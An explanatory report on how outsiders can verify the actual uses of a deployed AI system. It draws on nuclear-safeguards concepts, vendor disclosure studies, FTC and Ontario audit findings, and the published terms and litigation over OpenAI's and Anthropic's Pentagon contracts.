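# How outsiders can verify what a deployed AI system is used for

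## What it means to verify a use

Verifying the use of an AI system means trying to establish, from outside the organisation that runs it (the operator), what people there ask the system to do and what they do with its answers. This is difficult because the technology is so general. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers written requests in writing, can translate a treaty, repair a spreadsheet formula or go through a stranger's emails, and nothing in the model identifies any one of these as its intended use. Contracts, laws and proposed international agreements still set limits on use, and anyone who relies on such a limit needs a way to tell whether the operator keeps to it.

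### One agency, four uses

Suppose a government agency licenses a language model under a contract that allows lawful work and bans domestic surveillance. The model's "use" can then mean four different things.

The *described use* is what the vendor tells buyers and the public, for example that the product helps caseworkers get through paperwork. The *permitted use* is what the contract, agency policy and the law allow. The *declared use* is what the agency reports, for example in a public list entry stating that staff summarise correspondence in benefit-fraud inquiries. The *actual use* is what staff ask the model to do and the decisions its output informs.

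A system's actual use can differ from its advertised, permitted and declared uses without anyone lying. For example, a vendor may write its brochure before the sale, and an agency may file its declaration a year before a second team gets accounts and starts using the system to summarise the messages of people who organise demonstrations. This would breach the agency's contract, but an outsider could not detect it by reading the brochure, the contract and the declaration, because none of them would have changed.

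Evidence of the second team's work would have to come from the traces it leaves. A user sends the model a *prompt*, which is the request and any attached documents. Software around the model can record each exchange, or just its time and the user's account, in a *log*. Nobody can read millions of logged exchanges, so companies use *classifiers*, programs that sort each text into categories such as "possible surveillance" and "other". Who holds the traces depends on where the model runs. In a *cloud* deployment, the model runs on computers belonging to the supplier or a hosting company, and the agency sends its prompts there over a network. In a *local* deployment, the agency runs a copy on its own machines, and the supplier may see nothing after delivery.

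A *cryptographic hash* addresses the narrower worry that someone will alter a log before handing it over. It is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a different string, and working back from the string to the file is impractical. If the agency sends a regulator the hash of its January log on 1 February and produces the log in June, the regulator can recompute the hash and see whether anyone altered the file in between. The regulator can't detect exchanges that the agency left out of the log in January this way.

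Keeping such records costs little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. But the content of the records makes them awkward, since the prompts in a fraud inquiry consist largely of other people's letters. Some AI companies also let customers choose to have no data retained.

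### Five levels at which to look

An observer can see a use in broad outline or in detail. The table follows one request, "summarise this person's messages and list whom they write to most", through two projects at the agency.

| Level | What the observer learns | Fraud inquiry | Political surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | What kind of computing job the hardware runs | Inference, i.e. running a trained model to produce outputs | The same |
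| Model | Which model, in which version, answers | The licensed model | The same |
| Task | What the prompt asks for | A summary of someone's messages and contacts | The same |
| Purpose | Why the operator wants it | To find out whether a claimant hid a job | To find out who helps an organiser |
| Effect on a decision | What someone does with the output | The agency stops a benefit or closes the case | The agency puts names on a watch list |

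The two projects do not differ in the first three rows, which cover most technical evidence. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training a model and running it too coarse to verify most of the rules they have in mind, and both projects fall on the same side of it. Even a fuller record of the computing would not settle whether a job was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world, which would yield raw evidence of what ran, but it does not address that question. It also notes that computing power has many more innocent uses than fissile material or even DNA synthesis equipment.

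Even the model is hard to verify from outside. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers nine AI providers and found that, for most purposes, outsiders could not confirm from public documentation and standard access that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving. For the surveillance ban, though, the model matters less than the task. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening calls for an independent evaluation. It proposes attaching the evaluation to a defined service or decision process.

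Purpose is hard to verify, and people who police exports of AI chips have the same problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats where a chip is, who has it and what they do with it as separate questions. It rates on-site inspection as highly effective for verifying location. One method for checking use is to compare the buyer's stated purpose with its known line of business. The paper rates this method low because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company with a suitable business. The other method for checking use gets a medium rating, but it measures how much computing a cloud provider supplies to a customer, which is little evidence of why the customer wants it.

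To tell the agency's two projects apart, an outsider needs context from outside the prompt: the case number, the legal authority, the analyst's unit, and the memo requesting the summary. Even this may not be enough. The agency might open a real fraud file on an organiser because of her politics, with a real case number and every document in order. An outsider could detect the pretext only by comparing, across many cases, whom the agency chose to investigate and what it then did to them.

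### Who is outside, and what they want to know

An outsider is anyone who does not operate the deployment. The person whose messages the agency summarised is an outsider, and she wants to know only whether this happened to her and whether it affected her case. A regulator wants to know whether the agency follows the law across all its cases. Journalists and campaign groups often want to know the same thing, and although they can't compel an answer, they can still learn a lot. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a consortium of private groups called Landmine Monitor placed researchers in every country to gather facts on compliance with the landmine ban, and published the results each year. A rival state wants to know about scale and military purpose, and has little interest in individual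 benefit claims.

The supplier belongs on this list too. It made the model, but once the customer runs the system, the supplier is an outsider that doesn't know whether the customer is breaking the contract. Suppliers that serve their models from the cloud do look for misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which Anthropic reported finding and acting against people who used its model Claude to automate cyberattacks. The same document lists profiling users among the possible uses of systems that an organisation deploys only internally, where no external users can notice.

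How much access an outsider needs depends on the question. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy office, gives the example of a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination, who may need only a system's inputs and outputs. At an agency that handles claims, the same access would show an outsider only the task the system performs. It would also expose claimants' private messages to another reader. NTIA lists this kind of exposure among the main risks of outside access, along with legal liability for researchers and the loss of trade secrets.

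### Verification, monitoring, transparency and audit

UNIDIR defines *verification* as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. *Monitoring* supplies the information, through cameras, seismographs or human inspectors. A supplier that logs the agency's prompts is monitoring. Verification also requires the supplier or someone else to compare the prompts with the contract and reach a conclusion. *Transparency* means openness. The agency becomes more transparent when it publishes a list of its AI uses, but readers must still take its word for what the list says. *Silent Updates* describes the condition of the nine providers as "transparency without verifiability".

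An *audit* is a third party's assessment of how an organisation works, and it may include verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An auditor could therefore examine and approve the agency's training courses, access rules and complaints procedure without testing the claim that nobody uses the model for surveillance. A new model version or a new team with accounts can also make an audit's findings out of date, so *Frontier AI Auditing* gives each finding an explicit period of validity, and *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that checks continue after deployment.

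*Frontier AI Auditing* calls the most demanding standard "treaty-grade verification," which means that conclusions deserve confidence even if the audited party takes every opportunity to deceive. Physical inspection does not guarantee that this standard is met. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the real servers had already left, and inspectors were meant to see dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

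### Correct and complete

The standard terms for testing a declaration come from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to establish that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. A declaration is *correct* if its contents are true and *complete* if it includes everything it had to include. Under its comprehensive agreements with states, the IAEA (2013) has the right and the obligation to verify both, so that it can give credible assurance that a state has not diverted declared material and has no undeclared nuclear activities.

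IAEA inspectors concentrated on material at declared sites until 1991, when the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a chronology from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). In 1995, the IAEA's board reaffirmed that verification should cover the completeness of states' declarations as well as their correctness. The Model Additional Protocol followed in 1997. It is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

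In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an additional protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Such findings take extensive work. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 checked seals. The findings also depend on the state's cooperation. In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it would be unable to conclude even that declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

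Baker and colleagues took the IAEA's pair as the starting point for AI and divided it further. Put to the agency, their scheme gives four questions:

- Did staff really do the fraud work that the agency declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules? (An honest declaration can describe a breach.)
- Did anyone use the licensed system for something the agency left out?
- Does the agency have another system that it never mentioned, such as a freely downloadable model on a server in a different building?

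The scheme is designed for much larger users, who run thousands of specialised chips for months. Summarising the messages of a few hundred organisers takes far less computing power. The paper sets out six approaches to verification and suggests that two might work for small deployments, either by building security features into chips or by using devices that intercept the data passing between them.

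### Missed violations and false alarms

A check can fail by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, treats both as probabilities to fix in advance. It generally sets the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests at a low value such as 1%, and it plans samples to give a chosen chance of detection, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. To detect a violation, the inspector has to include a bad item in the sample and recognise it as bad.

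Suppose the agency sends 100,000 prompts in a month, 50 of them for political surveillance, and an inspector draws 1,000 at random. Each of the 50 has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.99^50, or 60%. The inspector therefore has about a 40% chance of drawing at least one. For a 90% chance, she would have to draw about 4,500. These figures assume that she recognises every surveillance prompt she reads. If she recognises only half of them, the 40% chance drops to about 22%, and if they are worded like prompts from a fraud inquiry, she may recognise none.

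A classifier can go through all 100,000 prompts. If it catches 90% of the surveillance prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 45 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Roughly one flag in 23 is correct, and somebody must read the private messages in the other 22 to rule them out. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demanding that computing clusters be switched off during the inquiry.

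### Why non-use is harder to prove

The agency can prove that it uses the model for fraud inquiries by producing some of them, but to prove that it never uses the model for surveillance, it has to account for all its other uses. Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a rule that requires a party to run some job, which needs only a check that the job took place as declared, and a rule that forbids a job, which generally also needs a check that the party's declarations are complete. The IAEA searches widely for signs of diversion or undeclared activity and, if it finds none, concludes that there was none, though it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. UNIDIR adds that perfect verification is also unnecessary, since a modest risk of detection can deter. That helps somewhat in the agency's case, provided that detection has consequences.

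UNIDIR also observes that a total ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987 partly for this reason, because any such missile would then be a violation. The surveillance ban lacks this advantage, even though it looks total. The agency is allowed to have the model and to summarise people's messages with it, so there is no forbidden object for an inspector to find.

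The safeguards system's accounting requirement might carry over better. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion includes removing nuclear material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". The state has to account for the material, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb. A contract could similarly count any agency prompt without a valid case number as a breach. Someone would need the authority to check those numbers against the case files, and prompts citing a fraud case opened as a pretext would still pass.

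## What vendors say a system is for

The agency first learns about the model from the company that wants to sell it. Before signing, a buyer can read the brochure, watch a demonstration, send a list of questions and ask for test results or security certificates. The vendor writes or arranges nearly all of this, and sometimes it also suggests what the system could be used for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviewed how agencies buy AI in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It found that in some cases companies had introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. In those cases, an outsider can't check the vendor's account against an earlier statement of what the agency needed.

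A vendor's description of what its product is for is weak evidence that the product works and weaker evidence of how customers will use it. The vendor can test whether the product summarises letters accurately, but buyers often see only the claim that it does. The vendor has no way to test what a customer will do with the product next year.

### Thirty-nine completed forms

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wanted to give buyers more systematic information than brochures provide. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, and in practice a vendor has to submit one to join. It has grown to more than 600 public bodies.

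Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors write on these forms. They collected 39 that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in all, nine of them from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which gives 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specifics. These are examples of real answers at each score:

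| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vendor of object-detection software describes its data as proprietary and legally collected | A chatbot vendor claims high accuracy in internal tests and gives no figure |
| 2 | A chatbot vendor names its government customers' own web pages as the source | A chatbot vendor reports 79.5% precision against a target of 90%, without a method |
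| 3 | A vendor of writing software explains that it trains on a random, anonymised sample of text from free individual accounts | No vendor reached this score |

Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products. Some vendors answered the performance question with business figures, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time.

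The 16 top scores show only that vendors stated clearly what their tools are for, such as handling building permits or spotting urban blight. The researchers scored the answers without testing the products, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the vendor has answered every question. A form can therefore get full marks for a use that the product handles badly or that no customer puts it to. The sample may also make the industry look better than a random one would, because these vendors had all joined a voluntary disclosure scheme.

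### Why vendors hold back

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for writing so little. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that a competitor could use freedom-of-information law to obtain whatever a vendor tells an agency. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Others did not have the information to disclose. The form is written as if whoever fills it in knows the whole system, but many vendors build their product on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and never learn what data went into it.

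Many vendors also treat the form as advertising, which is reasonable because the registry works as a marketplace. One small company wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a city government reported caring only about how the product solves the problem, not about the programming. This helps explain why vendors answer the question about intended use best. It is what prospective customers most want to know, and vendors risk little by answering it.

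Kuehnert and colleagues still think agencies should keep the form as a way to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an agency can then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. Another wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", and the agency can reply by describing the use it has in mind. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an honest, imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify quality based on the forms alone. They expect agencies will also need independent audits, trial runs and tests of their own.

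This is a good argument for buyers, but a much weaker one for other outsiders. The follow-up conversation is between the vendor and the agency, and excludes the claimant whose letters the model will summarise. She can read the form only because it is public, which is also one reason vendors put so little in it.

### When the buyer runs a test

Even a buyer that tests a product may give the result little weight. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, set out to approve vendors of AI scribes, which are programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into written notes. Vendors first attested that their systems met the requirements. They then received two simulated recordings, produced notes from them offline and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes.

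According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), medical evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario later approved. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody in the recording mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

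These errors hardly affected the outcome because accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, or about 4%. A presence in Ontario counted for 159. The pass mark was 371 with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no outside security audit report or certification, although all of them declared they had the necessary documents.

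### When a regulator checks the advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and two of its recent cases concern products sold as AI. In the first, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (August 2025), Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results.

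Those test results were the FTC's main evidence. Workado had taken its 98.3% from the students' tests on academic text, while its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday prose. On non-academic text, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case, an official called the product "no better than a coin toss", which fits the 53.2% figure but not the 74.5%. A customer who knew which model Workado was using could have looked up the same numbers.

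In the second case, a vendor advertised surveillance that it did not carry out. From 2023, Cox Media Group offered small businesses a service named Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick out relevant conversations overheard by phones, televisions and smart speakers. Its sales pitch included the question "Where do you want us to listen?" The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, compares the company's website, sales presentations and coached answers to sceptical customers with the service it delivered. The service used no voice data. Cox was reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup, and most of the people on them did not live near the customer's business. Another firm, MindSift, had supplied the service for Cox to sell under its own name.

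Anyone who believed Cox's website would have concluded that the company was eavesdropping on people at home. A vendor's description can therefore mislead outsiders by hiding surveillance or by inventing it.

Both cases ended in settlements. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, so a complaint is an accusation, not a court's finding. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, CyberScoop reported, but it must now have reliable evidence for any claim it makes about how well its detector works. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that Cox and two smaller firms agreed to pay a combined $930,000, and that their orders became final in August 2026 and last 20 years.

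Outsiders cannot count on a regulator to check every marketing claim, though. Mondaq's legal commentary *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* argues that the FTC has largely stopped bringing cases about what AI products can do. It notes that the commission took the rare step of reopening and setting aside its final order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant. The Cox orders suggest that the FTC will still act when the advertised technology does not exist.

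### After the purchase

Ontario's government made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to all its staff in October 2024, and it was the only generative AI website they were allowed to use. The Auditor General of Ontario found that it accounted for about 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025, and other popular sites accounted for the rest. About 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI-related websites in that period, and a Microsoft security tool rated around 60% of the sites as unsafe. The responsible ministry has since reported about 23,000 monthly users of Copilot Chat, but the auditor has not checked that number.

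Someone who studied Microsoft's description of Copilot Chat would have learned about only a small part of what Ontario's staff were doing with AI. The ministry didn't know much more. Its monitoring recorded which sites staff visited, how many people visited them and how large their queries and uploads were, but not what they did there.

Elsewhere, the figures tend to show what governments have bought. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* reports that Australian federal bodies hold about 29,000 paid licences for Microsoft's workplace Copilot, based on 67 bodies' answers to a senator. A licence shows that someone could use the product, but not whether they do or what for. Even purchases can be hard to trace. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that auditors examined ten New South Wales agencies and found that most did not centrally track their spending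 on AI.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention system called SoKAT in January 2023 because it had not brought enough improvement, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Other agencies could learn from this failure, but GAO found that none of the four departments and agencies it examined in depth was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases. The next buyer may therefore have to start again from the vendor's description.

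A system's purpose can also widen while the product stays the same. Ontario bought a facial recognition service to verify people's identity when they register for online government services, and expects to use it later to control access to social assistance and health programmes. The vendor tested 214 people in 2022 and said in its own report that the group was too small. A false rejection is a nuisance at registration, but it could delay somebody's benefits once the service controls access to them.

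The province announced that change in advance. There may be no announcement when another team borrows a tool or the original team finds a new purpose for it. Ontario's monitoring could not reveal such cases. Its 94% figure shows that staff used other products, but not how often they used an approved product for an unapproved purpose.

### What the agency's brochure would establish

The brochure in the running example describes a product that helps caseworkers get through paperwork. It would show that the vendor marketed the product for this work when the brochure was printed. A journalist could use it to ask the agency which caseworkers have accounts and whose letters they feed into the model. If the brochure also advertised a feature that maps a person's contacts, she would know the vendor had pitched it to government buyers, and she could look for it in the agency's own declaration.

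If a vendor doesn't advertise a particular use, an outsider learns almost nothing about whether the system is used that way, since a general language model can do many tasks without a special feature. The vendor may not have built the model, and may know little about what else it can do.

The FTC would also have no deceptive claim to pursue over the second team's surveillance, because the product would still help caseworkers with their paperwork, as the vendor said. The vendor's description would restrict the second team only if the contract prohibited all other uses.

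## What contracts permit and forbid

The second team's summaries would breach the agency's contract, which bans domestic surveillance. But the clause only defines what counts as a breach, so someone still has to find out what the staff did.

Five kinds of contract term affect how a customer uses an AI system. A permission states what the customer may do, and a prohibition makes exceptions to it. Incorporated law is a statute or policy that the parties cite instead of writing their own rule. An audit right lets the supplier, or someone it appoints, examine the customer's records. A remedy is what the supplier can do about a breach. The table compares an invented contract for the agency with the terms that OpenAI published in 2026 for its agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

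| Term | The agency's contract (invented) | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Any lawful work | "All lawful purposes" |
| Prohibition | No domestic surveillance | Several, including intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Incorporated law | A privacy statute | The Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, an executive order, Pentagon directives |
| Audit right | The supplier may inspect logs on 30 days' notice | None published |
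| Remedy | The supplier may suspend accounts | No clause published, though OpenAI says it could end the contract |

### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and published part of the contract's wording the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also announces three "red lines": no use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published clauses are narrower than the red lines, and most of the argument about the deal is about that difference.

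OpenAI's contract permits use of its model for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. If an analyst bought phone-location records from a data broker and asked the model who attended three protests, OpenAI would have to show that this was illegal to call it a breach. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a legal commentary, argues that a use which is only arguably illegal doesn't breach such a clause, and that there is too little case law on national security to make clear which practices are legal. This may be slightly too strong, because a court could decide years later that the search had been illegal all along, though somebody would have to know about the search and bring the case.

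Tech Policy Press concludes that a lawful-purpose clause permits domestic mass surveillance, because the government considers such surveillance sometimes legal. OpenAI replies that the Pentagon made clear that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both could be right if the Pentagon doesn't count the analyst's search as mass surveillance.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If the model ranks targets and an officer approves each one after ten seconds, the Pentagon could argue that the officer is directing the weapon and the model is not acting independently. If Pentagon policy requires no human control over a particular weapon, say one that shoots down incoming missiles, the clause would not apply, although the red line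 would. The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions, but only those for which the rules require a human's approval.

OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because it supplies them only from the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. This engineering argument doesn't address the case of an officer who has ten seconds to act on a model's rankings, since a model in a data centre can send him those rankings over a network. The contract also cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which *On AI Red Lines* says is concerned more with testing and compliance than with restricting specific uses.

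On surveillance, the February text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this clause allows a programme to scan a million people's messages, provided it has constraints such as searching only for listed keywords, requiring a supervisor's signature and deleting everything after 90 days. OpenAI would then have to rely on the statutes cited alongside the clause. The words "private information" also did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, drawing on reporting by Axios.

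OpenAI and the Pentagon responded to the criticism by adding two sentences, which OpenAI published on 2 March. The additions ban anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. This improves on the February text, because the analyst's search for protesters now looks like a breach whether or not it is legal.

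The hard cases now depend on intention. Anthropic had warned in its own talks with the Pentagon that its model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Suppose another analyst asks for a summary of a foreign official's correspondence, and the model adds unrequested profiles of forty Americans who wrote to the official. If the analyst searches those profiles a week later, that looks deliberate, but he may say that he was still working on the official. A log would record the request and the search, but not why he made them.

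The ban also protects only "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Ohio would probably fall outside it. A government lawyer might read the sentence's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, though OpenAI reads the sentence as a plain ban.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon assured it that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. An inspector could check this more easily than a claim about intentions by looking for NSA accounts, although another office could still run searches on the NSA's behalf. The two sentences published on 2 March don't contain this promise, so the public has only OpenAI's description of it.

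### When the law changes

A contract that incorporates the law can change in meaning when the law changes. OpenAI says its contract avoids this problem by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the current standards would still bind the Pentagon even if the government relaxed them.

The published wording only partly fixes which versions of the laws and policies apply. It dates only one document, the weapons directive of 25 January 2023. It cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 by title, but Congress has amended both many times since. The references to "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" carry no date. An unpublished clause may fix the versions of all these documents. If none does, the Pentagon could expand the uses it is permitted by rewriting a policy, and *On AI Red Lines* notes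 that a regulation "can be changed pretty much whenever".

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It would first have to discover the breach, which it says the design of its deployment allows. Termination would stop further use, but would not undo a watch list that analysts had already compiled. The people on the list generally couldn't enforce the contract, because they aren't parties to it.

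### Anthropic's two exceptions

OpenAI's deal followed the collapse of talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's customers agree by contract to a usage policy that restricts what they may do. The policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

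In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all the restrictions and license Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible which "existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a lawful-use clause permits those uses unless the contract separately bans them.

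The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in its operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI made its deal.

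Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. A flat ban does need interpreting, but so does a lawful-use clause, and in practice they differ in who interprets them. Under Anthropic's terms, the supplier could dispute the Pentagon's view of what counted as mass surveillance. Under a lawful-use clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and theirs may be the only opinion unless somebody sues.

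### Two courts, two statutes

The government excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the exclusions in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no proper basis for calling it a supply chain risk. The court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendors, but found the broader penalties illegal, including a ban on any defence contractor doing business with Anthropic.

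But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It decided the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), 2–1 on 25 September. The majority said the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of the company's views on regulating AI. After the oral argument, the administrative law blog Notice & Comment had pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a statute that agencies rarely invoke.

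The two opinions also differ on how far Anthropic's limits were only contractual. The appeals court's majority stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, and found that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. It also mentioned a dispute over whether the contractual bans covered a military operation then under way overseas. The California court examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of the government version, and found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had resolved them.

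Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier over its terms. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken those terms while they were in force. The public record from the litigation therefore covers in detail the wording each side wanted, but contains much less about what the Pentagon did with Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that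 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, a supplier that insists on banning certain uses will risk more than losing the sale, and so could one that insists on an audit right.

### The same licence for every supplier

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to include "any lawful use" language, the clause that Anthropic refused, in every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to LexBlog, the aim is to remove all usage-policy constraints beyond those that statute imposes. The Pentagon had not released the new wording when LexBlog wrote about it. The memorandum covers only Pentagon contracts, so it does not by itself bind civilian agencies like the one in the running example.

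The instruction seems to have survived the litigation so far. The California court did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose vendors who accept its terms, and the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat this term as essential. Google and xAI have also signed agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon sent its buyers new contract templates in October, but these implement a different policy, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. They tell suppliers of language models which documents to provide to show that their models are truthful and politically neutral. A supplier can therefore expect to account for its model's answers, while the licence requires the Pentagon only to obey the law.

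An outsider gains very little from a lawful-use licence, because it forbids only what the law already forbids. A journalist who discovered the protest search would have to argue about surveillance law, as she would without a contract. Standardisation might help her, because if the Pentagon published the clause and used it in every contract, she would at least know the wording without suing for it.

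### Which text is in force?

An outsider who wants to read OpenAI's full agreement with the Pentagon might currently have to sue. OpenAI released only snippets, and when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, neither the company nor its staff provided any. OpenAI announced on 2 March that it and the Pentagon had worked together to add surveillance amendments to the agreement. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day, citing people familiar with the deal, that the two sides had agreed on the language and not yet formally signed it.

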